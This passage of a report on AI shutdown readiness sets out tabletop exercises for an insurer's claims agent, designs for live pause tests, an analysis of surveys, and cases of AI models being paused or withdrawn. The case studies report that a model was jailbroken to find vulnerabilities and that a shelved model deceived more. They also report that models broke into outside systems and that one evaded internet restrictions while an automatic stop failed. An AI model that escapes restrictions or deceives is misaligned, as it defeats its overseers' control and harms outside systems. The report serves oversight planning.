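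As in the earlier calculation, a full pause would cost more than it saves, while a cap would produce a net saving. At minute 20, the defender therefore has a good case against pausing. A pause would also rely on ten assessors whom the insurer recently put on call for emergency housing claims and has never tested.

Fifteen minutes later, the insurer has a better option: it can hold each day's 400 repair claims and let the agent decide the other 3,600. After three days, 1,200 claims would be on hold, and the agent's spare capacity would clear them in little more than a day. The longest wait would be about three days, within the limit, and nearly all the wrong payments would stop. A group that has just chosen the cap should now switch to this option. The recorders should note whether it does, because people are often unwilling to drop a decision they have just defended.

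The same inject tests how the group treats an agent that has followed its instructions. The managers who approved the instruction wanted to pay customers faster, and may argue that a few overpayments are worth it. They could be right, but someone with the authority to accept that loss must then do so in writing.

One spare question is whether the group would have done the same if the two customers had received $500 too little. If the answer is no, the board has learned that its managers react faster when the company loses money than when its customers do.

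### Ninety minutes' notice

The second scenario starts at 14:00 on a Friday, when the agent is working well. It has a precedent in the restrictions on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

| Minute | Inject | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The supplier will withdraw the model at 15:30 and gives no date for its return | Who takes charge, and does the fallback start now? |
| 15 | Engineers can switch to another model that nobody has tested on claims | Use it, and with what limits? |
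| 35 | About 150 more claims will arrive before the cut-off | When should the agent stop taking new ones? |
| 60 | Only six of the ten on-call assessors answer | Who decides the other urgent claims? |
| 90 | The model is gone. The bank holds 40 payment orders it has not yet carried out | Cancel them, or let them go through? |
| Day 4 | The supplier expects the model back in another week | What has to change before the fallback runs out? |

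The players don't have to decide whether to stop, so the scenario mainly tests the fallback. The notice comes on a Friday, which gives the assessors the weekend to prepare if someone calls them in at 14:00, but by 17:00 many will have gone home.

A careful group might let the untested model summarise files for the assessors but not order payments, though the model is tempting because it would make the problem disappear. The group also has to avoid leaving claims half finished, so if the agent needs up to ten minutes for a claim, it should take its last new one at 15:20. That leaves about 28 more claims for staff. The payments at the bank should go through, because nothing was wrong with the agent that ordered them. Players who have rehearsed only for faults may cancel them out of habit.

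At minute 60 of the exercise, six assessors can decide 120 of the day's 200 emergency housing claims. The group has to find four more people or miss the one-day limit for 80 families.

The inject on day four presents a problem that no player can solve. The outage will last 11 days in total. To keep every wait within five days, the insurer would need to decide all 24,000 claims from the first six days by the time the outage ends. Its assessors, who took two days to start, have decided 2,000. Deciding the other 22,000 would require more than 3,100 decisions a day for a week, three times what the assessors can manage. At their normal rate, the longest wait would reach 8.75 days. The board is responsible for the failure because it chose how large a fallback to pay for. The supplier's estimate could also be wrong, and the insurer, like the officials in the European exercises, has no independent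 way to check it.

### Wrong payments found after 42 days

The last scenario uses the repair quotes again, but this time managers approved the instruction 42 days ago. Nobody noticed the problem because the reviewers checked each payment against the same instruction.

| Minute | Inject | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An auditor estimates that 2% of payments since then were wrong: 3,360 claims and $1.68 million, at an average of $500 each | What happens to the agent today, and who must hear of this? |
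| 10 | The errors lie among 16,800 repair claims. An engineer says the logs "should" show which claims those were | Who produces the list, who rechecks the claims, and by when? |
| 20 | Finance expects to recover a quarter of the money. Each request costs $150 | Ask everyone to repay, only some, or nobody? |
| 35 | The head of sales wants to hold the letters until the brokers have heard | Hold or send, and who decides? |

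The $1.68 million is already lost, so it does not count towards the board's $1 million limit on what the insurer would spend to put things right.

If each assessor rechecks 20 claims a day, 16,800 claims will take 840 days of assessor time. The new 30-day limit allows about 21 working days, so meeting it would take 40 of the 50 assessors. The remaining ten could cover only emergency housing if the agent had to stop during that month. The chair of the risk committee should decide between correcting old decisions quickly and keeping a fallback, because the choice is about how much risk to accept.

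The group also has to decide whether to ask for the money back. Suppose finance estimates from a sample that 400 customers received an average of $2,000 too much, and the other 2,960 about $300.

| Option | Cost of requests | Money recovered | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask all 3,360 | $504,000 | $420,000 | −$84,000 |
| Ask the 400 largest | $60,000 | $200,000 | $140,000 |
| Ask nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |

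Asking only the 400 to repay is the best choice financially. But those customers relied on the insurer's figures and may have spent the money on repairs, so the group should also discuss hardship and whether the regulator would consider the requests fair. Even if the insurer asks nobody to repay, it has to recheck the claims, because the same instruction may have led the agent to underpay some customers, and the insurer would owe them the difference.

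### Scoring the answers

The recorders compare each answer with the one the planners expected. An after-action template from Ready Rating, a US emergency preparedness programme, similarly lists the expected and actual outcomes of each objective side by side. The recorders then apply the board's limits, using the same three results as in the nine-cell grid.

| | Found today | Ninety minutes' notice | Found after 42 days |
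|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | **Pass.** Supervisor held the repair claims after 41 minutes; the limit is 60 | **Fail.** Nobody called in the assessors for 70 minutes | **Pass.** Supervisor held the repair claims after 12 minutes |
| **Operational** | **Not known.** Planned wait of three days, never tried | **Fail.** Longest wait of 8.75 days; the limit is five | **Not known.** Nobody could produce the list of claims |
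| **Financial** | **Pass.** Even a full pause would cost $165,000; the limit is $1 million | **Not known.** At least $445,000, and rising as waits lengthen | **Not known.** Nobody has estimated what underpaid customers are owed |
| **Political** | **Not known.** The group refused the broker, which might still leave | **Not known.** Two large brokers have not agreed to a suspension | **Fail.** Head of sales held the letters over the weekend; the limit is an hour |

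Few cells pass, because a discussion is often enough to justify a fail but rarely a pass. Auditors can copy each fail into the board's grid the same day.

Recorders should score what players decided, not how well they explained it. In the second scenario, the heads of claims and technology each gave a sensible account of the fallback, but each assumed the other had called the assessors. Times also need caution, because finding colleagues takes longer at 3:00 than on a Monday morning. The insurer's 41 minutes is therefore probably close to the best it could do.

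### What a failed exercise should change

Immediately after the last scenario, the facilitator asks the players what went wrong and why. CISA's handbook for evaluators calls this a "hot wash" and tells evaluators to trace each problem to its root cause. For example, they might trace poor communication between the heads of claims and technology to a plan that told managers to "activate the fallback" without saying who should do it.

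Each repair then needs an owner, a date and a way of proving that it works.

| Finding | Repair | Owner | Due | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody called the assessors | The supervisor calls them when the agent stops for any reason | Head of claims | 2 weeks | An unannounced call-out |
| No list of affected claims | Engineers extract it from the logs | Head of technology | 1 week | Auditors check 50 entries |
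| Reviewers repeated the agent's error | They check payments against the policy, not the agent's instructions | Chief risk officer | 1 month | Auditors plant wrong payments in the sample |
| Letters held up | Only the chief risk officer may delay them | Chief executive | 2 weeks | The same inject again |
| The trigger ignores a rate of exactly 2% | A new trigger | Chief risk officer | 1 month | A calculation of missed and false alarms |
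| The fallback lasts only six days | More capacity, or less reliance on the agent | Board | Next meeting | A live test |

Some repairs create new problems. If the insurer lowered the trigger from three wrong payments in 100 to two, an agent with a normal error rate of 0.5% would set it off by chance on about one day in eleven, or 33 times a year. The insurer could instead count errors over a week. A trigger of eight or more in 700 payments would catch a true error rate of 2% about 97% of the time and raise a false alarm in only about 3% of weeks, but the agent could lose $280,000 before the week ended. Using both triggers would be sensible. After two errors in a day, the supervisor could hold the affected type of claim, and eight in a week could lead to a pause.

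If the fallback is too small, better procedures will not fix it. The board has to pay for more capacity, give the agent less of the work, or keep the process running on the terms already described for a failed row of the grid. It should raise the five-day limit only if it has learned something new about how long customers can safely wait.

The head of sales also held up repayment letters in an earlier exercise, over 1,000 claims. A repeated failure is more serious than a new one because either the earlier repair did not work or nobody made it. The board should ask the chief executive which it was.

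It helps to run the same scenario with different people. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one AI crisis scenario, with players acting as senior US national security officials. The insurer could run its scenario separately with its day and night supervisors. If both get stuck at the same inject, the problem is probably in the plan, but if only one does, that supervisor may need more practice. Neither should be penalised for a poor result, or the next group will focus on looking good.

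## When is a live test needed, and how many organisations have done one?

The tabletop exercise left six of the insurer's twelve results "not known". The insurer can resolve some of them with little effort, for example by having an engineer extract the list of affected claims from the logs. For others, such as whether customers' waits would stay within the limit, it has to stop all or part of the process and see what happens.

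### What discussion cannot show

Official guidance separates exercises in which people talk from those in which they act. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, written for NIST by Grance, Nolan and colleagues, covers both. JAMK's *What is a cyber exercise* quotes NIST's definition of a functional exercise, in which people perform their actual duties. According to *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, operations-based exercises involve a real response, such as contacting people or mobilising staff and equipment. These exercises range from a drill, which usually checks one function, to a full-scale exercise, which takes the most planning and training time according to FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises*.

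The insurer's engineer can say in a discussion that she would stop the agent's program and revoke its credentials. When she tries this in a live test, she may find that her login lacks permission, or that a scheduled job restarts the agent at midnight.

A discussion can also miss work that depends on the agent if none of the participants know about it. For example, the fraud team might use a list that the agent produces every night, but have nobody in the exercise. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, quoted by ITPro, describes a similar problem on a larger scale. She says AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks, and someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

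Only practice can show whether each assessor still decides 20 claims a day, as the insurer's plan assumes.

Few studies appear to have measured how well people's results in an exercise predict their performance in a real emergency. Even a live test is an imperfect guide, because it usually stops an agent that is working properly, at a planned time. It therefore shows little about how quickly people would notice a fault or agree to act on it. A tabletop exercise that introduces realistic events as it runs can test this better.

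A live test is worth its risk if the process is critical, evidence that is easier to get has not already shown a failure, and the result could change what the board does. In the tabletop exercise, it took 70 minutes for anyone to call in the assessors. If the insurer stopped its agent for three days before fixing this delay, customers would suffer while it confirmed a problem it already knew about. For software that dispatches ambulances, a full stop may never be justified, and the board would have to rely on smaller tests and a backup that runs alongside the main system.

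### Six tests in order of risk

The sequence below is a synthesis, with illustrative limits for the insurer.

| Test | What to measure | What could go wrong | Call it off if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a copy of the agent | Time to halt, and any actions after the order | The copy still has a connection to the real bank | Any instruction reaches a live system |
| Give 5% of claims to staff | Time and errors per claim, compared with the agent's | Some customers wait longer than others | Any of these claims has waited two days |
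| Run one shift on the fallback | Claims decided, planted errors missed, failed logins | Urgent claims get lost in the queue | More than 25 emergency housing claims are waiting |
| Switch to another model | Time to switch, and errors in a sample | The new model pays the wrong amounts | More than 2% of the sample is wrong |
| Restore an earlier version | Time until it gives correct results | It misreads newer records or pays claims twice | It makes one duplicate payment |
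| Stop the agent for three days | Times to halt and to fallback, longest wait, cost, objections | Waits exceed the board's limits | An emergency housing claim has waited 18 hours, or over 5,000 claims arrive in a day |

**Stopping a copy** of the agent is a purely technical test that involves no real claims, so engineers can repeat it many times, including at awkward moments such as halfway through a payment. If the copy halts correctly in all of 30 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. After 300 attempts without a failure, the plausible maximum falls to about 1%. But the copy may have different permissions from the real agent, so engineers also need to stop the real one at least once, as the insurer did for four hours in May.

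**Giving 5% of claims to staff** means 200 claims a day, enough to occupy ten assessors. If software chooses the claims at random, any large difference in errors is probably due to who decided them. Five days would provide 1,000 claims to compare with 1,000 of the agent's. The insurer should exclude emergency housing claims, because those families have the most to lose from a delay. The agent would still be running, so the fraud team would still get its nightly list and the test wouldn't reveal that the team depends on the agent. It also wouldn't show whether fifty people could log in at once, because only ten would need to.

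**Running one shift on the fallback** does reveal some of these problems. About 1,333 claims arrive between 9:00 and 17:00. If the assessors decide 1,000 of them, the agent can use its spare capacity to clear the other 333 in eight hours. Even if the assessors decided none, the agent would catch up in 32 hours, so most customers would hardly notice. The ten assessors on call could decide 25 emergency housing claims, the limit, in about an hour.

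A test announced in advance would not show how long the assessors take to start, so auditors can measure that separately by calling all fifty without warning one morning and recording when each is ready to decide a claim. A test lasting one shift may also overstate how well the fallback works, because people can keep up a pace for a day that they could not sustain for a week.

**Switching to another model** is riskier than using a slow fallback that keeps customers waiting, because a bad model can pay out money the insurer never recovers. The insurer can first have the new model assess 2,000 old claims without acting on them. If its decisions differ from the agent's on 60, assessors can concentrate on those, but they should also check some of the other 1,940 because both models may have made the same mistake. The new model could then handle 5% of live claims, with every payment held for a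 day.

The backup should come from a different developer, so that one company's outage cannot disable both models. The test should also include a call to the supplier. *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026), a report by the data security company Kiteworks, cites the company's previous survey, in which 89% of respondents had never practised responding to an incident with their AI suppliers.

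**Restoring an earlier version** involves two changes, going back and then returning to the current version, and either can fail. Knight Capital's experience suggests that engineers should first pause the agent and try the old version in isolation. The insurer can also use this test to check whether it can identify past decisions. If auditors check 50 entries on the list of 16,800 repair claims from the tabletop exercise and find them all correct, up to about 6% of the list, or 1,000 claims, could still be wrong. Checking entries also cannot reveal claims missing from the list, so the auditors should pick some payments from the bank's records and check whether the matching claims are on it.

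**Stopping the agent for three days** is the only one of these tests that shows the whole fallback starting up and then working as the queue grows. The assessors need two days to get ready, so a one-day stop would end too soon. The three-day test also checks the earlier estimates of the backlog, the longest wait and the cost. A mid-month stop could still miss a report that the agent prepares on the last day of the month.

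The insurer has to call off a test early enough to restart safely. If an emergency housing claim has a one-day deadline and the checks before a restart take six hours, the insurer has at most 18 hours to call off the test. The limit of 5,000 new claims a day is there in case of a storm, because above that rate the agent could not clear the backlog by itself.

Someone outside the claims department should decide when to call off a test. If that person ends it because the fallback could not cope, the process fails the test. If a storm ends it, the result is "not known". Without this distinction, the head of claims could avoid a failing result by finding a reason to stop early.

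A serious objection to the three-day test is that it would delay thousands of real customers to prepare for something that may never happen. If the chance of a real three-day stop is 5% a year, an annual test would cause, on average, twenty long stops for every one it prepared for, which is hard to justify. The insurer could run the smaller tests every year and reserve the full stop for when it first relies on the fallback or changes it substantially. It can also learn from unplanned stops, such as a six-hour supplier outage, by having auditors record what the assessors managed to do. This would provide evidence without adding to customers' delays.

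### How hospitals prepare

Some hospitals now plan how to switch off an AI tool before they start using it, according to Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health technology leaders (Bruce, 2026, *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*). This timing makes sense because the hospital still has the staff and procedures that the tool might replace. It could test the switch before launch without disrupting care, but would have to repeat the test once people depended on the tool.

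UCHealth, a health system in Colorado, uses AI agents for administrative documents, patient flow, billing and scheduling. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that republished reporting by Becker's, lists their safeguards as full activity logs, live dashboards, strict permissions and an immediate kill switch. The agents cannot order treatment. Elsewhere, AI may prepare an order, but a clinician must accept it. Richard Zane, UCHealth's chief medical and innovation officer, attributes this limit to regulation, liability and culture, and says the models could already do more.

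Keeping the clinician's approval probably also makes the AI easier to stop, because a clinician who approves every order still practises part of the job. The benefit is smaller for scheduling, where an agent could take over the whole task and leave staff with no practice at it.

Hospitals also have to care for patients when their main computer systems fail. Parkview Health (2025) bought a separate cloud-based store of patient information for this purpose. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records*, the store is isolated from the hospital's network, receives updates from the main record almost immediately, and works on a smartphone. But it is read-only, so clinicians need another way to record new treatment. An insurer could similarly give its assessors a copy of the claim files that they can open without the agent or its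 network, but they would likewise need somewhere to enter their decisions.

A plan for computer downtime may not help with AI that is still running but getting worse. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI investment strategy for health systems*, Jeff Gautney, chief information officer at Rush in Chicago, says clinicians expect a computer system to give the same output every time, but AI does not. He relies on front-line staff to notice when the AI starts to go wrong. Sudipto Srivastava of Montefiore Health System in New York adds that healthcare organisations are much better at adopting technology than at retiring it.

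Hospitals may not have tested their ordinary recovery plans well either. Kiteworks' *Data Security & Compliance Risk*, a forecast published in December 2025, reports that 77% of healthcare respondents had not tested their targets for recovery time and maximum data loss. The percentage is imprecise because those respondents were only part of a sample of 225, but it suggests that a board should ask a hospital for test results even when its downtime plan looks thorough.

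### What the surveys measured

No survey appears to have measured how many organisations have stopped a working AI process and run the work on a fallback. The closest figures come from four surveys published in 2026. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in IT audit, security and privacy, published one, and Kiteworks surveyed a similar group. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) is a June press release about a study supported by the software company Rubrik. Rubrik's research unit, Rubrik Zero Labs, published its own survey, *The State of the Agent* (2026), in April.

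| Survey | Who answered | Main result | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | Over 3,400 professionals in IT audit, governance, security and privacy | 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident | ISACA sells training and credentials in AI audit, security and risk |
| Kiteworks | 459 security, compliance and technology professionals | 79% lacked a kill switch for AI agents; elsewhere the report says 70% | Kiteworks sells software for controlling sensitive data |
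| Economist Enterprise | 804 senior executives at organisations with at least $500 million in revenue, all using agents | 30% had "robust, fully tested" rollback | Rubrik sells software for undoing agents' mistakes |
| Rubrik Zero Labs | 1,625 IT and security leaders | None could undo specific agent actions without a full system reset | The same as above |

In ISACA's poll, 32% of respondents thought they could halt an AI system within an hour and 7% thought it would take longer. Most of the rest did not know, but that does not mean their organisations would be slow, since a privacy officer, for example, may not know how quickly the engineers can stop an agent. The 59% quoted earlier for Europe comes from 681 respondents to the same poll, and ISACA reports that 21% of them could halt a system within half an hour.

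Only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). By comparison, 38% had a comprehensive AI policy, so many organisations have written rules but do not practise a shutdown. The other 88% includes the 39% of respondents who did not know whether their organisation had a shutdown process, and may include others whose organisation had one but tested it rarely or never. Among those who did know, about a fifth had a process that their organisation tested regularly.

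The Kiteworks figure is harder to interpret. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026), a blog post that ends by offering a product demonstration, says 79% of organisations lack a "tested" kill switch. The full report gives 79% as the share with no kill switch at all, tested or not. Elsewhere it says 30% have one, which would leave 70% without. A note defines a kill switch as a formal, documented ability to end an agent's operations on demand, so an organisation that could cut an agent's network access might still have answered no. Kiteworks used AI to analyse the data and help write the report, and warns that this can introduce errors.

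Both percentages also include organisations that may have nothing to switch off, because only 64% had AI in production. If every kill switch belonged to an organisation with AI in production, between a third and nearly half of those organisations would have one. Many would still lack one, but far fewer than 79%.

Kiteworks asked separately about testing and found that 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested whether they could shut down an agent. The other 77% cannot all have tested a formal kill switch, because fewer organisations than that have one. Some may have tested a less formal method, and others may not have known whether they had run a test.

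Rubrik supported one survey in which 30% of organisations had fully tested rollback and ran another in which nobody could undo an agent's specific actions. Both results could be accurate, because an executive might count restoring a whole system from last night's backup as rollback, while Rubrik Zero Labs asked about undoing one action without a full reset. For the insurer, the first would mean restoring the entire claims database and the second would mean correcting a single payment. The surveys also had different respondents, with senior business executives in the first and IT and security leaders in the second. Still, exactly zero among 1,625 people is surprising enough to suggest that the question's wording had a large effect.

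Each sponsor benefits if readers conclude that they are unprepared. That may affect which questions a sponsor asks and which answers it puts in the headline, though it does not make the numbers false. The Economist Enterprise release also says that 98% of organisations have had a disruptive incident involving an agent, which suggests a broad definition of "disruptive". In the same survey, 43% said their recovery processes did not cover all agents or types of incident. A board could check for such gaps in its own company by comparing the recovery plan with the register of AI processes.

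The percentages cannot be compared directly because they describe different groups and different abilities: halting a system, having a formal switch, and undoing an agent's actions. They are also not failure rates, because the surveys recorded what people said about their employers, not how many organisations tried to stop their AI and could not. "Tested" could mean anything from pressing a switch on a copy of the system to running a department by hand for three days.

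In Kiteworks' survey, 22% of the organisations that had deployed AI said they had revised, rolled back or restricted at least one deployment in the previous year because of data security concerns. That is about 65 organisations, but Kiteworks did not report how many of them had trouble keeping the work going.

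## What happened when AI was paused, limited or reversed in practice?

Real stops are better evidence than surveys or the insurer's invented results, although few organisations publish much about them. The four cases below, from 2025 and 2026, are a forced pause, a voluntary pause, a limit and a reversal. All four made the news, so they are not a representative sample, and stops that went smoothly are probably missing. In each case a board would want to know who decided, how much notice people had, how long the change took, who or what did the work instead, what disruption followed and how it ended.

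### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of partners working on cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disagreed that this justified a recall, and later said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

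The order's terms set only a limit, since Americans could have kept using both models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An organisation can apply a limit only if its software can identify the cases the limit covers. If a regulator told the insurer to stop using its agent for claims in one region, and the claims system did not record regions reliably, the insurer would have to pause the agent everywhere.

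Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV. By 9:59 pm, requests to either model returned an error that directed users to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as AI Central's *Grounded* reports. The stop therefore took at most four hours and 38 minutes. That is fast for a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But nobody at Anthropic had to decide whether an alarm was real, which took most of the insurer's time in the earlier example. Customers had no notice.

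The fallback was good by the standards of these cases, because Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models kept running and a customer could switch to one of them the same evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes what switching could involve. A company first had to find every internal tool, sales platform and automated workflow that called the withdrawn models, including any that did so under another name. Before sending the work to a different model, it also had to consider whether its promises to customers, data-handling rules or validation procedures required a new review.

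Nobody appears to have published a measurement of any customer's losses. NDTV quotes Ashish Tandon of the security company Indusface, who called the withdrawal "an operational shock, not a policy abstraction" for Indian companies. Chandrakant Agrawal of AppSquadz told NDTV that losing a model can disrupt whole business processes redesigned around AI. Neither named a company that had to stop work, or said how long any disruption lasted or what it cost. Both run technology companies, and their advice to use several suppliers is sensible whether or not any customer lost money in June.

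Large losses would also have been surprising, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Few organisations could have rebuilt a process around it in that time, or lost the staff who used to do the work. But Greenberg Traurig points out that some software automatically adopts a supplier's newest model, so a company could have come to rely on Fable 5 without choosing it.

The stop itself met little political resistance. Anthropic objected in public but complied that evening, then worked with the government on new safeguards. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, though customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer.

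The model behaved slightly differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Within days, users complained about tighter restrictions on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. A customer that restored its old setup on 1 July without testing it could have had some of its work sent to a different model.

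Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, more than three times as long as the insurer's fallback can last. If the insurer's agent had run only on Fable 5 and its staff had needed two days to start, the longest wait for a decision would have been nearly 15 days, against a limit of five. With Opus 4.8 as a tested backup, the insurer might have been disrupted for only an evening. The case is good evidence that a supplier's model can disappear without warning for weeks, but it shows almost nothing about how a company would cope if it lost a model it had relied on for years.

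### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic's next pause was voluntary. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, when it acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

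This was much easier than pausing a working process because Anthropic had not started the training it postponed. It had no half-finished actions to find and no customers to serve by other means. Dozens of staff had already moved from building models to security, alignment and monitoring, and the company was moving well over 100 more, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged in a note that it would make up for some of the delay, though far from all of it (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

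Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much later dangerous AI capabilities would arrive. The median estimate was two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The two views are compatible, because a company can lose six weeks on one training run while its researchers keep finding improvements to use in the next.

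Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. This sounds like a smaller commitment but could matter more, because the wait applies to every new model and the delays add up. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. Lifland used the same forecasting model, so the results do not confirm each other independently.

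Likewise, directors of an ordinary company learn very little from a report that managers "paused the AI for six weeks" unless they know which part stopped and what continued.

The financial cost of the delay is unknown. Anthropic warned in its share-sale documents that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is poor evidence that the delay had no financial cost, because the shares were joining a set of global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them, according to Tech Trenches.

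The same post questions how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pause happened, since outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day training begins. The author still believes some delay occurred, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its filing of 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to continue. Amodei has said the delay will last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory, so the pause had not ended in early December.

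### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI stopped at a later stage. In September 2026 it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had already trained. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model deceived more and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

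Customers had never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so they kept using their existing models. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It presumably lost some revenue in the meantime but does not appear to have published a figure. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which people already relied on, it reversed the decision within days.

The useful part of the case for a board is that a failed pre-release test triggered OpenAI's response. OpenAI tested the model against a standard and acted on the failure, even though it had planned to launch the following month. The insurer could likewise set a pass mark that every new version of its agent must reach before it handles live claims.

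### Whether a laboratory could pause the AI it works with

Neither company stopped using AI in its own work. Stopping would be a harder test, because AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A laboratory that found a serious fault in its internal models might need those same models to fix it.

OpenAI came closest to a live test in July 2026, after its models broke into systems at Hugging Face. The company paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for certain kinds of work, including runs in which they could execute code. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it does not give a sum. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in mid-August the largest planned training runs were still on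 hold, while smaller ones and work on customer products continued.

A second pause followed in September, when a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access. An automatic stop failed to trigger, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after an alert. OpenAI then stopped all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed on 1 October, after 11 days by OpenAI's count.

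Those 11 days run from the incident on 20 September. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision to halt development came only hours after a disclosure on 25 September. If so, most of the affected work stopped for about six days. A company that reports the length of a pause should therefore say which work stopped on which date.

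These pauses show that a leading laboratory can stay in business without its newest models for a week or two, but not that it can do without AI. Before restarting, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to search its research environment for weaknesses, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. Part of the repair therefore depended on AI. People might have found the same flaws unaided, but perhaps not in 11 days.

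For most faults, a laboratory would normally fall back on its previous model. Gould and Bostock say waiting periods cause such short delays because researchers continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. But that fallback fails if the older model has the same fault, or if an attacker has reached the system that runs both models.

Two published figures give very different impressions of how a laboratory would manage without AI. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If engineers went back to their 2024 output, they would produce about 2% of today's code, which would hardly count as a fallback in the insurer's terms.

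An estimate based on research progress is less bleak. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that its models were improving very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. If losing that help returned the company to its earlier pace, six weeks without AI would still produce about as much progress as three weeks at the current pace. That is probably optimistic, since staff already had some help from AI in the earlier period and may since have lost practice at working without it.

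The estimates differ partly because the amount of code written is a poor measure of research. AI can write a lot of code that nobody urgently needs, and researchers also spend time choosing experiments and waiting for results. A laboratory's board could get a better estimate by having one team work for a week with only the previous model, then for a day with no model.

The tasks should include some that cannot wait. Unlike a late experiment, an unrepaired security hole or a failure in a product used by millions might harm people outside the company. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A single switch that turns off every model could also turn off the ones that monitor for problems.

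### What a laboratory's board could ask to see

Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version of METR's study because it could have helped competitors speed up their own research. Directors, unlike outsiders, owe the company confidentiality, so managers have much less reason to keep that evidence from them. The questions below are a synthesis.

| Question | Evidence a director could ask for |
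|---|---|
| Did the pause happen? | The training schedule from before the decision, and usage records for the computers since then |
| What has to improve before training starts? | Written conditions, dated before the work on them began |
| How much can staff do with the previous model? | Tasks that a team completed in a week without the newest one |
| What can they do with no model? | The time engineers took to repair a planted fault by hand |
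| What else stops when the models stop? | A list of security and monitoring tools that use them |
| Does the emergency stop work? | Times from every past stop, including those where the automatic control failed |

The second question would address an objection that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raises in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out. A condition as vague as "security is satisfactory" would not address this objection.

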